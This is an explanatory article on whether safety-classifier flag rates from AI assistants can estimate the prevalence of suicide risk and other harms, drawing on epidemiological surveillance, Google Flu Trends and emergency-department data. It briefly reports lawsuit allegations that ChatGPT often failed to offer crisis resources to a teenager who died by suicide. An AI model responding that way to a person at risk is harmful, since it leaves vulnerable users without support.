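# Can safety-classifier trigger rates from deployed AI assistants measure real harm?

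## What a trigger rate counts and what harm surveillance requires

A safety classifier is an automated system that checks what people type to an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, and what the assistant writes back, for signs of danger. It scores a message or conversation and flags it when the score passes a threshold. Companies built these classifiers to steer individual conversations, for instance by deciding when to show a helpline number, but anyone who holds the logs can also count the flags. The trigger rate is the share of messages, conversations or users that a classifier flags in a given period. Companies have begun to publish such figures, and lawmakers have begun to require them, as evidence about suicide risk, violence and abuse among users.

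Regulators and parents usually want to know the prevalence of a condition rather than the trigger rate. Prevalence is the true share of messages, conversations or users that have the condition, whether or not they were flagged. Epidemiologists have worked for decades on the gap between reported signals and prevalence, because clinics and laboratories also report imperfect signals of disease. They call this work surveillance. *Updated Guidelines for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems*, written by German, Lee and colleagues for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2001, defines it as the continuing, systematic collection and analysis of data on a health event in order to act against it. The guidelines require a clear case definition, a written rule for which symptoms, test results or behaviours make a case and with how much certainty. A safety classifier uses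 a threshold instead, which may not agree with the case definition. Checking the threshold against the definition requires ground truth, the best available independent determination of whether the condition is present, such as a clinician's label or a recorded event.

### From one message to a published count

Suppose someone in a long exchange with an assistant writes that they no longer see a reason to go on, and a classifier scores the message. OpenAI's moderation service, which outside developers can use, returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories, three of them about self-harm. It also returns a yes or no, in a field named "flagged", based on whether a score crosses a threshold that somebody chose.

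The choice of confidence cut-off can greatly change the number of triggers counted. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide after months of talking to ChatGPT, and the plaintiffs in the resulting suit allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages in his chats for self-harm content. According to the passage of the complaint quoted by Tech Policy Press, 181 of these scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. Counting only those above 90% would reduce the total for the same chats to about one-sixteenth.

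Half or fewer of the messages flagged with "above 50% confidence" may have been true cases. Wu and Resnick (2024) warn in *Calibrate-Extrapolate* that a classifier's score need not be a calibrated probability, so among items that all score 0.8, the share of true cases may be far from 80%. In one of their simulations, a fifth of the items were true cases, but adding up a strong classifier's raw scores as if they were probabilities gave an estimate of nearly 40%. After they fitted the scores to a labelled sample, the estimate was 20.4%. Counting the items above a threshold, known as "classify and count", has the same weakness because it treats every flagged item as a true case and every other item as a non-case.

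Companies respond to flags in different ways. Anthropic runs a suicide and self-harm classifier over active conversations on Claude.ai, and a flag brings up a banner with links to crisis support. The banner then does not reappear for about two hours, according to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, so a count of banners can fall well short of a count of flags. For violence, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a review in which trained staff assess each flagged account or conversation in context. They may dismiss it, ban the user or escalate the case, and the company notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to others. For self-harm, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) also describes a feature that lets adults nominate someone for the company to alert. ChatGPT first tells the user that an alert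 may follow. Reviewers then look at the conversation, and the company alerts the contact only if the reviewers find a serious concern.

One user's bad evening can be counted as forty flagged messages, one flagged conversation, one flagged user, one banner, one human review or no notifications. Each count is accurate, so a figure published without its unit is close to useless.

### Inputs and outputs

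Many systems score both the user's prompt and the assistant's response. *Llama Guard* (2023), an early safety classifier built on a language model, treated these as separate tasks with separate test results. Input flags record what users write, and output flags record how the assistant responds. A rise in input flags is therefore not evidence of misconduct by the assistant. It might mean more distress among users, or only that more distressed people have come to trust the product.

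Output flags reflect the assistant's conduct more closely, but still imperfectly. OpenAI tells developers that a refusal can itself trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful content. The same ambiguity arises in the Raine case, where the plaintiffs count 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT. According to Fortune (2025)'s summary of the allegations, the chatbot sometimes offered crisis resources and often did not. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reported OpenAI's reply in court that ChatGPT had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times. A classifier that responds to the topic would flag both the referrals and the harmful replies.

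The comparison between users and assistants also depends on the classifier. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 conversations that users of five assistants had shared publicly and ran two toxicity classifiers over them. (Toxicity differs from suicide risk, but the counting problem is the same.) Detoxify, a pre-trained multilingual model, flagged 4.1% of user turns and 1.6% of assistant turns, while OpenAI's moderation service flagged 2.9% of user turns and 3.2% of assistant turns. Users therefore look more toxic than assistants under Detoxify but slightly less toxic under OpenAI's service. The two tools also disagree about individual messages. In *WildChat* (2024), an earlier collection of ChatGPT logs, Detoxify flagged 8.12% of user turns and OpenAI's service flagged 6.05%, but both flagged the same turn in only 3.73% of cases.

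Output rates also depend on what users write. Within each of the five products, Yan and colleagues found that conversations with more toxic users had more toxic replies, with rank correlations between 0.45 and 0.66. An output rate can therefore rise because the users changed, even if the assistant's behavior did not. A fairer measure of the assistant uses the input as its denominator. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) takes as its denominator the conversations in which US users seek support about suicidal ideation or self-harm, and as its numerator the ones among them in which the AI encourages it or fails to discourage it. The framework's search found no public source with complete data on these conversations, so it relied on incident reports. The reports for 2025 mixed six individual cases with three safety tests and three composite accounts.

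### Four readings of a flag

At minimum, a flag marks risky language, meaning text that resembles what the classifier's designers wanted to catch. This reading is hard to dispute, apart from the classifier's errors.

A flagged conversation does not always come from a person at risk. Anthropic's protocol on suicide and self-harm deliberately extends detection to users who want advice on helping someone else in distress, and to fiction with significant themes of suicide. A novelist or a worried sister can therefore trigger the same support banner as someone in danger. This is sensible for a banner, and Anthropic writes that it would rather offer support to people who do not need it than miss someone who does. But a count of people at risk based on these flags would include the novelist and the sister.

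Treating a flag as a sign of injury requires a further inference, which psychiatric research can help assess. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) pooled 71 studies that recorded whether people had expressed suicidal thoughts and whether they later died by suicide. In the cohorts outside psychiatric care, 0.3% of those who had expressed such thoughts died by suicide. Across all the cohorts, 1.7% did, over an average follow-up of nine years. Only 41% of the people who died by suicide had expressed suicidal thoughts at the earlier assessment, and outside psychiatric settings only 22% had. The studies varied enormously, so the pooled figures are rough, and death is not the only injury worth counting. But if chat users even roughly resemble these cohorts, a perfect detector of suicidal talk would mostly flag people who will not die by suicide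 and would miss more than half of those who will.

The strongest claim someone could draw from a trigger rate is that the assistant caused an injury. Nobody disputes that Adam Raine talked to ChatGPT about suicide or that he died, but OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused his death. According to Bloomberg Law, the company's filing cites risk factors that he had described as going back several years before he first used ChatGPT. The flags on his messages cannot settle the dispute, because they could look much the same whether the chatbot made his death more likely, made it less likely or had no effect. Showing causation requires a comparison with what would have happened without the chatbot, which a count of flags does not provide.

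### The arithmetic of a trigger rate

Fix one condition, say that the user in a conversation is at risk of suicide, and suppose that ground truth exists for it. Three quantities then describe the classifier's errors. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the classifier flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged items that are true cases. Flags can come from only two places, cases that the classifier catches and non-cases that it flags by mistake, so:

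trigger rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

This example assumes one million conversations, a prevalence of 0.15%, a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%. The prevalence matches OpenAI's estimate, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), of the share of weekly users who show explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. The error rates are illustrative.

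| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At risk | 1,200 | 300 | 1,500 |
| Not at risk | about 1,000 | about 997,500 | 998,500 |
| Total | about 2,200 | about 997,800 | 1,000,000 |

The trigger rate is 0.22% and the positive predictive value about 55%. Although the classifier flags only one harmless conversation in a thousand, nearly half of its flags are false because harmless conversations are so numerous. The positive predictive value falls further as the condition becomes rarer. If one conversation in 10,000 were a true case, the same classifier would make 80 true flags and the same 1,000 or so false ones, and its positive predictive value would be about 7%. OpenAI compares its own detection to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

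In the main example, the trigger rate overstates prevalence by almost half because the false flags (about 1,000) outnumber the missed cases (300). The two would cancel at a prevalence of roughly 0.5%, and above that level the same classifier would understate prevalence. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a paper from Pinterest, derives the general formula for the relative error, in which sensitivity shifts the error by a constant and the false-positive rate is divided by the prevalence. False flags therefore dominate the error when the condition is rare.

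The chance of a false flag also depends on the unit counted. Suppose the 99.9% applies to each conversation, and a company reports the share of users flagged at least once in a week. If errors are independent, a user at no risk has about a 1% chance of a false flag after ten conversations that week and nearly 5% after fifty. The share of users flagged would then rise with heavier use, even if risk stayed the same. This is one reason to track exposure, the amount of use (users, conversations or hours) over which harm could have occurred, which supplies the denominator of a rate.

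### The Rogan–Gladen correction

In Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, the frequency of positive tests is already a "bad estimate" of prevalence, and the paper supplies the adjustment that now bears its authors' names. It is the identity above, solved for prevalence. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, set out the algebra. Multiply out the last term and collect everything that contains prevalence:

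trigger rate = (1 − specificity) + prevalence × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Move the first term on the right across and divide:

prevalence = (trigger rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator subtracts from the trigger rate the share of conversations the classifier would flag if there were no cases. The denominator is a true case's chance of being flagged minus a non-case's chance. For the million conversations, whose unrounded trigger rate is 0.21985%, the formula gives (0.0021985 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.0011985 / 0.799 = 0.0015, which matches the true rate of 0.15%.

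It does so because the example supplies the error rates exactly. Suppose instead that an analyst sees the same trigger rate, knows the sensitivity, and has to guess the specificity:

| Assumed specificity | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.27% |
| 99.95% | 0.21% |
| 99.9% | 0.15% |
| 99.8% | 0.02% |
| 99.7% | −0.10% |

Lowering the assumed specificity by a tenth of a percentage point removes most of the estimated cases. The negative value in the last row is impossible, and Edwards and colleagues interpret such results as a sign that the assumed error rates are incompatible with the observed rate. Errors in the assumed sensitivity change the estimate far less. At the correct specificity, sensitivities from 70% to 90% give estimates from 0.17% down to 0.13%.

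A company with an enormous volume of traffic may still not know the prevalence of harm to within a factor of three if it has labelled too few harmless conversations. Edwards and colleagues give a variance formula with one term for the main data and one for each of the samples used to estimate the two error rates. With a million conversations, 200 labelled true cases and 10,000 labelled non-cases, the formula gives a 95% interval for prevalence of about 0.07% to 0.23%. Almost all of that width comes from the non-cases, because the classifier would wrongly flag only about ten of them, too few to estimate its specificity precisely.

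The formula also fails when the classifier does no better than chance, because the denominator is then zero, and it gives little help when the classifier flags almost nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an automated judge that graded AI agents as they carried out transactions in conversation, and puts the judge's sensitivity at about 20%. The judge flagged nothing in one set of conversations, so reweighting its flags could not recover the defects it missed. Where it did raise flags, a reported rate of one defect in ten was compatible with a true rate anywhere from 29% to 56%. This range is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the sensitivity figure and the reported rate used different units.

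### Level, trend and alarm

The purposes that German and colleagues list for surveillance data include measuring the burden of a disease, following its trend and guiding immediate action. The corresponding uses of trigger rates are to measure the level of harm, follow its trend and raise an alarm. The requirements differ enough that a trigger rate can be unsuitable for one use and work well for another.

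A level is an estimate of how much harm there is. It needs a case definition, a sensible denominator, and error rates measured on the same unit and on similar traffic. Antibody testing in the first months of Covid-19 shows how strict these requirements are. A study in Santa Clara County, California, found 50 positives among 3,330 people, or 1.5%, with a test that had given two false positives in 401 samples known to be negative. That false-positive rate, about 0.5%, would leave a real prevalence near 1.1%. But a validation sample that small cannot rule out a false-positive rate of 1.5%, which would account for all 50 positives. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) re-analysed the data and found them inconclusive about prevalence, while variation in the test's sensitivity between 80% and 95% made no difference. The condition there was perhaps seven times as common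 as the one in the million-conversation example.

Tracking a trend is less demanding than estimating prevalence. German and colleagues note that a system with low sensitivity can still follow a trend if its sensitivity stays reasonably constant. With a classifier, specificity must also stay constant. Under the identity, if prevalence in the example doubles from 0.15% to 0.30%, the trigger rate rises from 0.22% to 0.34%. That is an increase of only 55%, so the percentage change understates the rise in prevalence. But subtracting one trigger rate from the other removes the constant background of false flags, and dividing the difference of 0.12 percentage points by 0.799 recovers the true rise of 0.15 points. The trigger rate moves in the same direction as prevalence even when the error rates are unknown, provided that the classifier beats chance and no drift has occurred. Drift here means any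 change in users, language, product or classifier that alters how flags relate to true cases. Trends must also account for exposure, since the raw count of flags will double when the number of conversations doubles.

An alarm prompts someone to look into a possible problem, either with one person or across a population. OpenAI's review queues handle alarms about individuals. A sudden jump in flags across a country, for example after a celebrity's suicide, would be an alarm about a population. Neither use requires knowing the prevalence. Both depend on speed and on the share of alarms that turn out to be real, so a 2004 CDC framework judges outbreak detection on its timeliness and on the balance between sensitivity and predictive value. German and colleagues apply predictive value to both single cases and outbreaks. When it is low for cases, investigators follow up people who are not ill.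 When it is low for outbreaks, the result is what they call a "pseudo-outbreak", an artifact of the surveillance system that can lead to a costly investigation and needless worry. The example's positive predictive value of 55% might be tolerable where the response to a flag is a helpline banner, but it would be a poor basis for sending the police to someone's home, which is why a human reviewer checks the flag before anyone calls them.

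## Google Flu Trends: estimating illness from web searches

Between November 2008 and August 2015, Google ran a service called Google Flu Trends, and used the frequency of certain search queries to publish estimates of flu activity in the United States. A trigger rate is a similar measure, since it counts how often a classifier flags a message. Official figures came out a week or two after each estimate, so outsiders could check Google's numbers over several seasons.

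Those figures came from the CDC. Its network of doctors and clinics reports weekly what percentage of patient visits are for influenza-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat and no other known cause. Google built its model to predict that percentage.

### How Google chose its queries

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, counted the 50 million most common US queries of 2003 to 2008 by week and by state. They divided each count by all the searches made in the same place that week, so that growth in Google's traffic would not look like an outbreak. Their software then fitted 450 million models, testing each query separately in each of nine regions, without information about its meaning, and scoring how closely it tracked the CDC's percentage. Finally, the researchers added up the best-scoring queries in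 order and found that the sum of the top 45 best matched data held out of the fit.

All 45 queries in the model were related to flu, for example to its symptoms, remedies or complications. But 19 of the next 55 queries on the list had nothing to do with flu, and only the cut-off at 45 kept them out of the model. Some of them concerned high school basketball, whose season coincides with flu season. Accuracy fell steeply once the sum included the 81st query, "oscar nominations".

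The model has a single explanatory variable, the combined share of searches Q(t) that the chosen queries make up in week t. From this it predicts I(t), the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness:

logit(I(t)) = α × logit(Q(t)) + ε

Here logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), α is one coefficient for all regions, and ε is an error term. When both shares are small, a given percentage rise in flu-related searching always produces about the same percentage rise in the estimate, regardless of who is searching. The Rogan–Gladen correction has separate terms for sensitivity and specificity, but this model combines the search habits of sick and healthy people in α and depends on those habits staying the same.

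At first, the estimates closely tracked the CDC's figures. Across the nine regions, the correlation averaged 0.90 in the years used for fitting and 0.97 in 2007–08, which the researchers had kept aside as a test. Ginsberg and colleagues nonetheless warned that worried but healthy people might search more in a pandemic and inflate the estimates, and that an ordinary event such as the recall of a cold remedy could cause a false alert. They thought the data most useful as a prompt for further investigation.

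### The missed first wave of 2009

When a new flu virus, H1N1 or "swine flu", reached the United States in the spring of 2009, well outside the usual season, the model's estimates were far too low. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared ten seasons of Google's estimates with official data. It measured the size of each epidemic by its excess, the amount by which flu-like visits rose above the expected seasonal baseline. In the first wave of the pandemic, the model's estimate of the national excess was about 3% of the excess in the official data. In New York City, flu-like illness reached 14.3% of emergency-department visits, while Google's highest estimate for New York State was 1.4%.

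In *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (2011), Cook, Conrad and colleagues at Google and the CDC traced the problem to a change in what people searched for. Queries about complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia made up 48% of the original model's search volume. During the pandemic, people made far fewer of these searches than past flu levels would have predicted, although searches for "symptoms of flu" kept pace with doctor visits. In September 2009, Google switched to a new model with about 160 queries, roughly four times as many as before. Queries about complications made up 17% of its volume, and queries about flu symptoms made up 69%, up from 8%.

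Cook and colleagues report that in the first wave the new model's estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the CDC's figures, compared with 0.29 for the original. However, Google had used data from that wave to build the new model, so the 0.95 doesn't show how well it would estimate flu from new data. The comparison also leaves out two weeks of intense news coverage.

The 0.29 also depends heavily on which weeks are counted. Olson and colleagues used a different set of weeks for the same wave and found an R² of 0.91 for the original model, or a correlation of about 0.95. Correlation measures whether two series rise and fall together, and it stays the same if every value in one of them shrinks by the same factor. A model could therefore correlate almost perfectly with official data and still miss nearly the whole epidemic. Likewise, a high correlation between an AI company's flags and some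 outside measure of harm would not show that the flags give the right level of harm.

### Overestimates and the end of the service

The new model did well in its first real test, the autumn wave of 2009, when it had an R² of 0.98 and captured 74% of the national excess. Later its estimates drifted upwards. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that they were above the CDC's figures in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. In the first week of 2012 the estimate was about 65% too high, but few people noticed because there was little flu at the time.

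They did notice the following winter, when Google estimated that 10.56% of doctor visits in the week of 13 January 2013 were for flu-like illness and the CDC reported 4.52%. Olson and colleagues found that Google's estimated excess for the whole 2012–13 season was 2.7 times the official excess nationally and about three times in New York City. The R² that season was still 0.90.

The service would also have given poor warning of epidemics. Olson and colleagues dated the start of each epidemic as the first of several consecutive weeks above a statistical threshold. The original model's national estimates never crossed that threshold in the spring of 2009. The new model's estimates crossed it eight weeks before the official data did in both 2011–12 and 2012–13, and peaked three weeks late in 2012–13.

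Google revised the model again for the 2013–14 season. Lazer and colleagues found that its errors were smaller, but it still overestimated the peak by about 30%. They also found that Flu Trends was not significantly better than a simple model that estimates current flu using only the CDC's figure from two weeks earlier. In *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) found that repeating the most recent official figure gave more accurate forecasts than Flu Trends.

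In October 2014, Google announced a US model that, unlike earlier versions, would take in CDC data as the flu season went on (Stefansen, 2014, *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine*). Ten months later, Google announced in *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (2015) that it would stop running its public Flu Trends site and give the search data to research groups and the CDC.

### Doctor visits and confirmed flu

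All these comparisons treat doctor visits as ground truth, but many people with a fever and a cough do not have flu. Ortiz, Zhou and colleagues (2011), in *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States*, cite studies in which 20% to 70% of patients with flu-like illness tested positive for the virus during flu season. They compared Google's weekly estimates with the CDC's weekly figures for doctor visits and the weekly share of laboratory tests that found flu, over five winters from 2003–04 to 2007–08.

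| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Google's estimates and doctor visits | 0.94 |
| Doctor visits and laboratory-confirmed flu | 0.85 |
| Google's estimates and laboratory-confirmed flu | 0.72 |

Google had fitted its model to doctor visits, so its high correlation with them (0.94) is unsurprising. Its correlation with laboratory-confirmed flu was lower (0.72), partly because of nine unusual weeks out of 166. Seven of those weeks were in November and December 2003, when flu arrived early and drew heavy news coverage. Without the nine weeks, the correlation rises only to 0.82. The laboratory data are also imperfect because doctors choose whom to test.

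A safety classifier could show the same pattern. If a company tunes it to match human reviewers' labels, it may agree closely with those labels and much less closely with what happens to users afterwards.

### What went wrong

Critics and Google's own engineers have offered three main explanations: overfitting, news coverage and changes to the search engine.

Overfitting means that a model has learned coincidences in its training data instead of a lasting relationship. Google had searched through 50 million queries for the ones that best matched 1,152 data points, and the basketball queries show that this method could pick out searches that merely shared a season with flu. Whether overfitting caused the 2009 failure is less clear. The 45 queries in the model did concern flu, and the model passed its test on 2007–08, although that season was another ordinary winter. The findings of Cook and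 colleagues suggest a narrower fault, that the model had learned how people search during winter flu and was then applied to an outbreak in spring and summer.

Google blamed news coverage for the overestimates of 2012–13. Publicity can certainly change what people type. When the New York Times printed one of the model's queries in a 2008 story about the launch, Google saw searches for that query rise immediately. Copeland, Romano and colleagues (2013) explain in *Google Disease Trends* that the company had designed its filter for sudden search spikes to handle news stories that fade within three to seven days. In 2012–13 the extra searching lasted all season.

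Copeland and colleagues hypothesize that the news caused this extra searching. Lazer and colleagues doubt it because large proportional errors had appeared a year before the coverage. They add that Google's chart of news volume seems to begin only in 2010, which leaves out the scares over bird flu in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009, when the model did fairly well. But Google had used data from both periods to build the 2009 model, which partly explains the good match and weakens this second objection. The autumn of 2009 is better evidence for their objection because the model was then making estimates in real time.

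Lazer and colleagues suspect that Google's changes to its search engine contributed to the high estimates. Google reported in June 2011 that its results now suggested additional searches, and in February 2012 that they now listed possible diagnoses for symptoms such as "fever". Either feature could lead people to make more flu-related searches without any increase in flu. The timing fits, since the run of high estimates began in August 2011, but this explanation too is an inference. Outsiders could not test it directly because Google kept the list of queries secret, saying that publishing it would change what people typed. Operators of AI assistants can similarly change trigger rates, without any change in harm, by updating a classifier or redesigning the product.

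The most concrete evidence comes from a calculation in which Copeland and colleagues re-estimated the worst weeks with other versions of the model. For the week of 13 January 2013, when the true figure was 4.52%, the results were:

| Version | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Model in use, built in 2009 | 10.56% |
| Same method, retrained on data from 2003 to 2012 | 8.21% |
| Elastic Net, which gives each query its own weight | 5.82% |

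Retraining alone removes about two-fifths of the error, and separate weights remove nearly four-fifths. A better-maintained model would have been much less sensitive to the extra searches, whatever caused them.

Google's accounts of how often it updated the Flu Trends models conflict. Cook and colleagues wrote in 2011 that the company updated them every year. Copeland and colleagues say it did not, because the 2009 model had been performing well. Stefansen later wrote that the original model was "retrained just once per year". Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, list revisions only in 2009, 2013 and 2014, which supports Copeland and colleagues.

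### Combining searches with official data

Defenders of search data argue that Google's mistake was to use searches alone. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (Yang, Santillana and Kou, 2015) introduced the best-known alternative. ARGO is short for "autoregression with Google search data", and an autoregression predicts a series from its own past values. ARGO uses past CDC figures, including those from the same time of year in earlier seasons, and adds individual search queries, each with its own weight. Every week it refits all the weights to the previous two years of data and drops queries that add no useful information, keeping an average of 14 out of 100.

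Yang and colleagues compared estimates from several methods with the CDC's eventual figures. The table gives each method's typical error (root mean squared error) as a multiple of the error from repeating last week's official figure, so a value above 1 means the method was less accurate than repeating that figure. The plain autoregression uses the last three official figures.

| Period | Flu Trends | Plain autoregression | Autoregression plus Flu Trends | ARGO |
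|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 pandemic | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 2010–11 | 1.11 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2011–12 | 3.02 | 1.05 | 1.38 | 0.81 |
| 2012–13 | 4.45 | 1.19 | 1.28 | 0.69 |
| 2013–14 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 2014–15 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| Whole period | 2.22 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.61 |

The two middle columns differ only in whether the model includes Google's estimates, so comparing them shows most clearly what searches contribute. The estimates improved accuracy a good deal in the pandemic and the season after it, though the pandemic figures may overstate the benefit because Google's 2009 model was fitted to data from some of those weeks. In the next two seasons, the estimates made the autoregression less accurate. ARGO was more accurate than either model in every ordinary season, but it also uses a longer official history than the plain autoregression, so searches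 alone don't explain the whole gap.

Searches were more useful for tracking changes in flu than for measuring its level. Yang and colleagues correlated the week-to-week changes in each method's estimates with those in the CDC's figures. Over the whole period, the correlation was 0.71 for Flu Trends, 0.76 for ARGO and 0.44 for a baseline that reused the previous week's CDC figure. In 2012–13, when Flu Trends' estimates of the level were least accurate, its correlation was still 0.50, compared with 0.13 for the baseline.

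Kandula and Shaman make the fullest defence of Flu Trends itself. The CDC's first figure for any week is provisional because some clinics report late, so they argue that Flu Trends should be compared with what officials could have known at the time. They corrected Google's estimates with a statistical model that used the previous three weeks of official and Google figures. Excluding 2012–13, this cut the mean squared error by 44%, from 0.382 to 0.215. Estimates for the same week based on official reports alone had an error of 0.301, so combining the two sources was more accurate than using either alone. Adding the corrected estimates also improved forecasts up to four weeks ahead.

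Two details limit this defence. In 2012–13 the correction removed 89% of Google's error, but the remaining error of 0.617 was larger than the 0.431 from using official reports alone. Kandula and Shaman also write that the corrected estimates were more accurate than the CDC's own first figure for the week, but in another table in their paper the average error of those first figures is 0.143, below the 0.215 for the corrected estimates. The advantage of the corrected estimates therefore seems to be that they arrive about a week sooner.

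In *Accurate regional influenza epidemics tracking using Internet search data*, Ning, Yang and Kou (2019) report that a regional version of ARGO had 30% less error than the best alternative they tested for 2009 to 2018. But in *Improved Real-Time Influenza Surveillance*, Clemente, Lu and Santillana (2019) note that Flu Trends and similar systems had not produced acceptable estimates for developing countries in Latin America.

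All of these corrections depend on regular, up-to-date official data. When searches and doctor visits diverge, ARGO can adjust its weights within a week or two. No health agency publishes a weekly count of suicidal crises among chatbot users, so a company could not correct its trigger rates in this way. The nearest substitute would be a calibration sample, a set of conversations that people label to learn how the classifier's scores relate to ground truth, and the company would have to renew it often.

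### Suicide-related searches and deaths

Flu is a favourable case for search data because it is common, rises and falls sharply each year, and sends many people to a doctor. Suicide is closer to what AI companies try to detect, and the evidence that search data can track it is much weaker.

In *Low validity of Google Trends for behavioral forecasting of national suicide rates* (2017), Tran, Andel and colleagues compared search volumes with national suicide rates in the United States, Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and found that the search volumes were of little use for forecasting. They also criticised earlier work for failing to control for spurious associations, which arise easily because any two series with a seasonal pattern or a long-term trend tend to correlate.

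Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal relationship of suicide-related internet searches and suicide rates in Korea*, addressed this problem by "prewhitening", which removes the part of a series that its own past predicts. They then compared searches for 25 terms with weekly suicide rates. Searches for "psychiatry" and "workplace stress" correlated with the suicide rate of the same week in both 2016–2019 and 2020–2023. Neither phrase mentions suicide, so a suicide classifier would probably not flag either.

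*Cross-Correlation Analysis of Monthly Google Search Volume and Suicide in Taiwan, 2012–2022* had a similar result. Of the 37 search terms it examined, the two that predicted a rise in monthly suicides in the whole population were "pain" and "Taiwan economy". The researchers tested each term at delays of one, two and three months, which makes 111 comparisons. If these were independent, five or six would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance, so two hits are weak evidence without a correction for the number of tests.

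Explicit queries about suicide and self-harm are little better as a measure of harm. In Canada, Khodabandehloo, Lang and colleagues (2026) found only a weak association between searches for "how to kill yourself" and hospital admissions for self-harm (*The association between Google Trends suicide-related Internet searches and self-harm hospitalizations*). In Britain, *Modest google trends associations with mental health patient and general population deaths* (2026) found no significant association between pro-suicide queries and suicide deaths, and only a few significant associations for other terms. Choi, Han and Hong (2023) note in *Association Between Internet Searches Related to Suicide/Self-harm and Adolescent Suicide Death* that earlier findings varied with people's age, the period and the country.

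The searches may still be related to distress. McHugh and colleagues found that most people who express suicidal thoughts do not die by suicide, so a count of searches could track distress quite well and still be a poor measure of deaths.

The British researchers suggest that crisis helplines may also explain the missing association. Google has shown them above such searches in the UK since 2010, and they may have prevented some of the deaths that the searches would otherwise have predicted. The researchers did not test this idea. AI assistants also respond to flags with helpline banners, so a weak correlation between flags and deaths could mean either that the classifier is poor or that the banners are preventing deaths.

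## Emergency-department surveillance: useful alarms from imperfect signals

Emergency departments record why each patient came, usually in a few typed words, before a doctor has made a diagnosis. Health agencies collect these notes and search them for early signs of disease, which epidemiologists call syndromic surveillance. The search is crude because it matches words and codes, much as Google Flu Trends matched queries. But investigators can check a match against the patient's chart, and Google had no such record to check a query against. As a result, researchers know much more about the errors in these counts and about what the counts are useful for despite those errors.

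### From a typed complaint to a count

In the United States, state and local health departments share emergency-department records with the CDC through the National Syndromic Surveillance Program (NSSP). *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts* (Singichetti, Cammack and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 83% of the country's emergency departments contribute. Each record has a chief complaint, which is the reason for the visit in the patient's or staff's words, and later gains one or more diagnosis codes.

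The Alaska Native Epidemiology Center's *Syndromic Surveillance Chief Complaint Flyer* (2025) gives a sample record. The complaint begins "BIBA pt c/o headache, fever, SOB" (brought in by ambulance, patient complains of headache, fever and shortness of breath) and ends by mentioning vaping. The visit counts towards flu-like illness, respiratory illness and lung injury from vaping. The diagnosis codes list only pneumonia and nicotine dependence, so a system that read only the codes would have missed the vaping.

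A syndrome definition is a long search query, made of codes, words and exclusions, that determines which visits count. The program's software, ESSENCE, applies it to every incoming record. According to *Syndrome Definition Development Process* (2024), the earliest categories used only the chief complaint, and the developers later combined the complaint and diagnosis fields so that the software could search both.

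Complaints arrive sooner than diagnoses. *Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Emergency Department Visits* (Hartnett, Kite-Powell and colleagues, 2020) reports that 74% of visits reach the program within 24 hours, but the program typically takes a week to receive three-quarters of the diagnoses. Yesterday's count therefore relies mainly on complaints and can change as the diagnosis codes come in.

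### A simple alarm rule

To raise an alarm, an analyst compares today's count with the count expected on an ordinary day. One widely used rule, C2, takes its expectation from a single recent week. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* gives the formula:

C2 = (today's count − baseline mean) / baseline standard deviation

The baseline is the seven days that ended three days ago, and the rule raises an alarm when C2 exceeds 3.

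Suppose a hospital's daily visits for vomiting in the baseline week were 14, 25, 20, 16, 27, 18 and 20. The mean is 20 and the standard deviation is about 4.7, so the alarm threshold is 34 visits. If the next three days bring 27, 32 and 36 visits, the rule raises an alarm on the third. A related rule, C1, has no gap between the baseline and today, as *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* explains. On the third day, its baseline would include the outbreak's first two days, which would raise the threshold above 40, so the 36 visits would not trigger an alarm.

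Even with no outbreak, C2 would raise an alarm on about 1.5% of days, or five or six times a year for one series of counts. This estimate assumes that the counts vary independently around a constant average, following a bell curve. If the analyst knew the true average and standard deviation, false alarms would occur only about once in two years. But C2 estimates both from seven days of counts, and when those counts happen to be similar, the threshold is too low. A state that ran C2 on eight syndromes at each of twenty hospitals would get about 900 false alarms a year.

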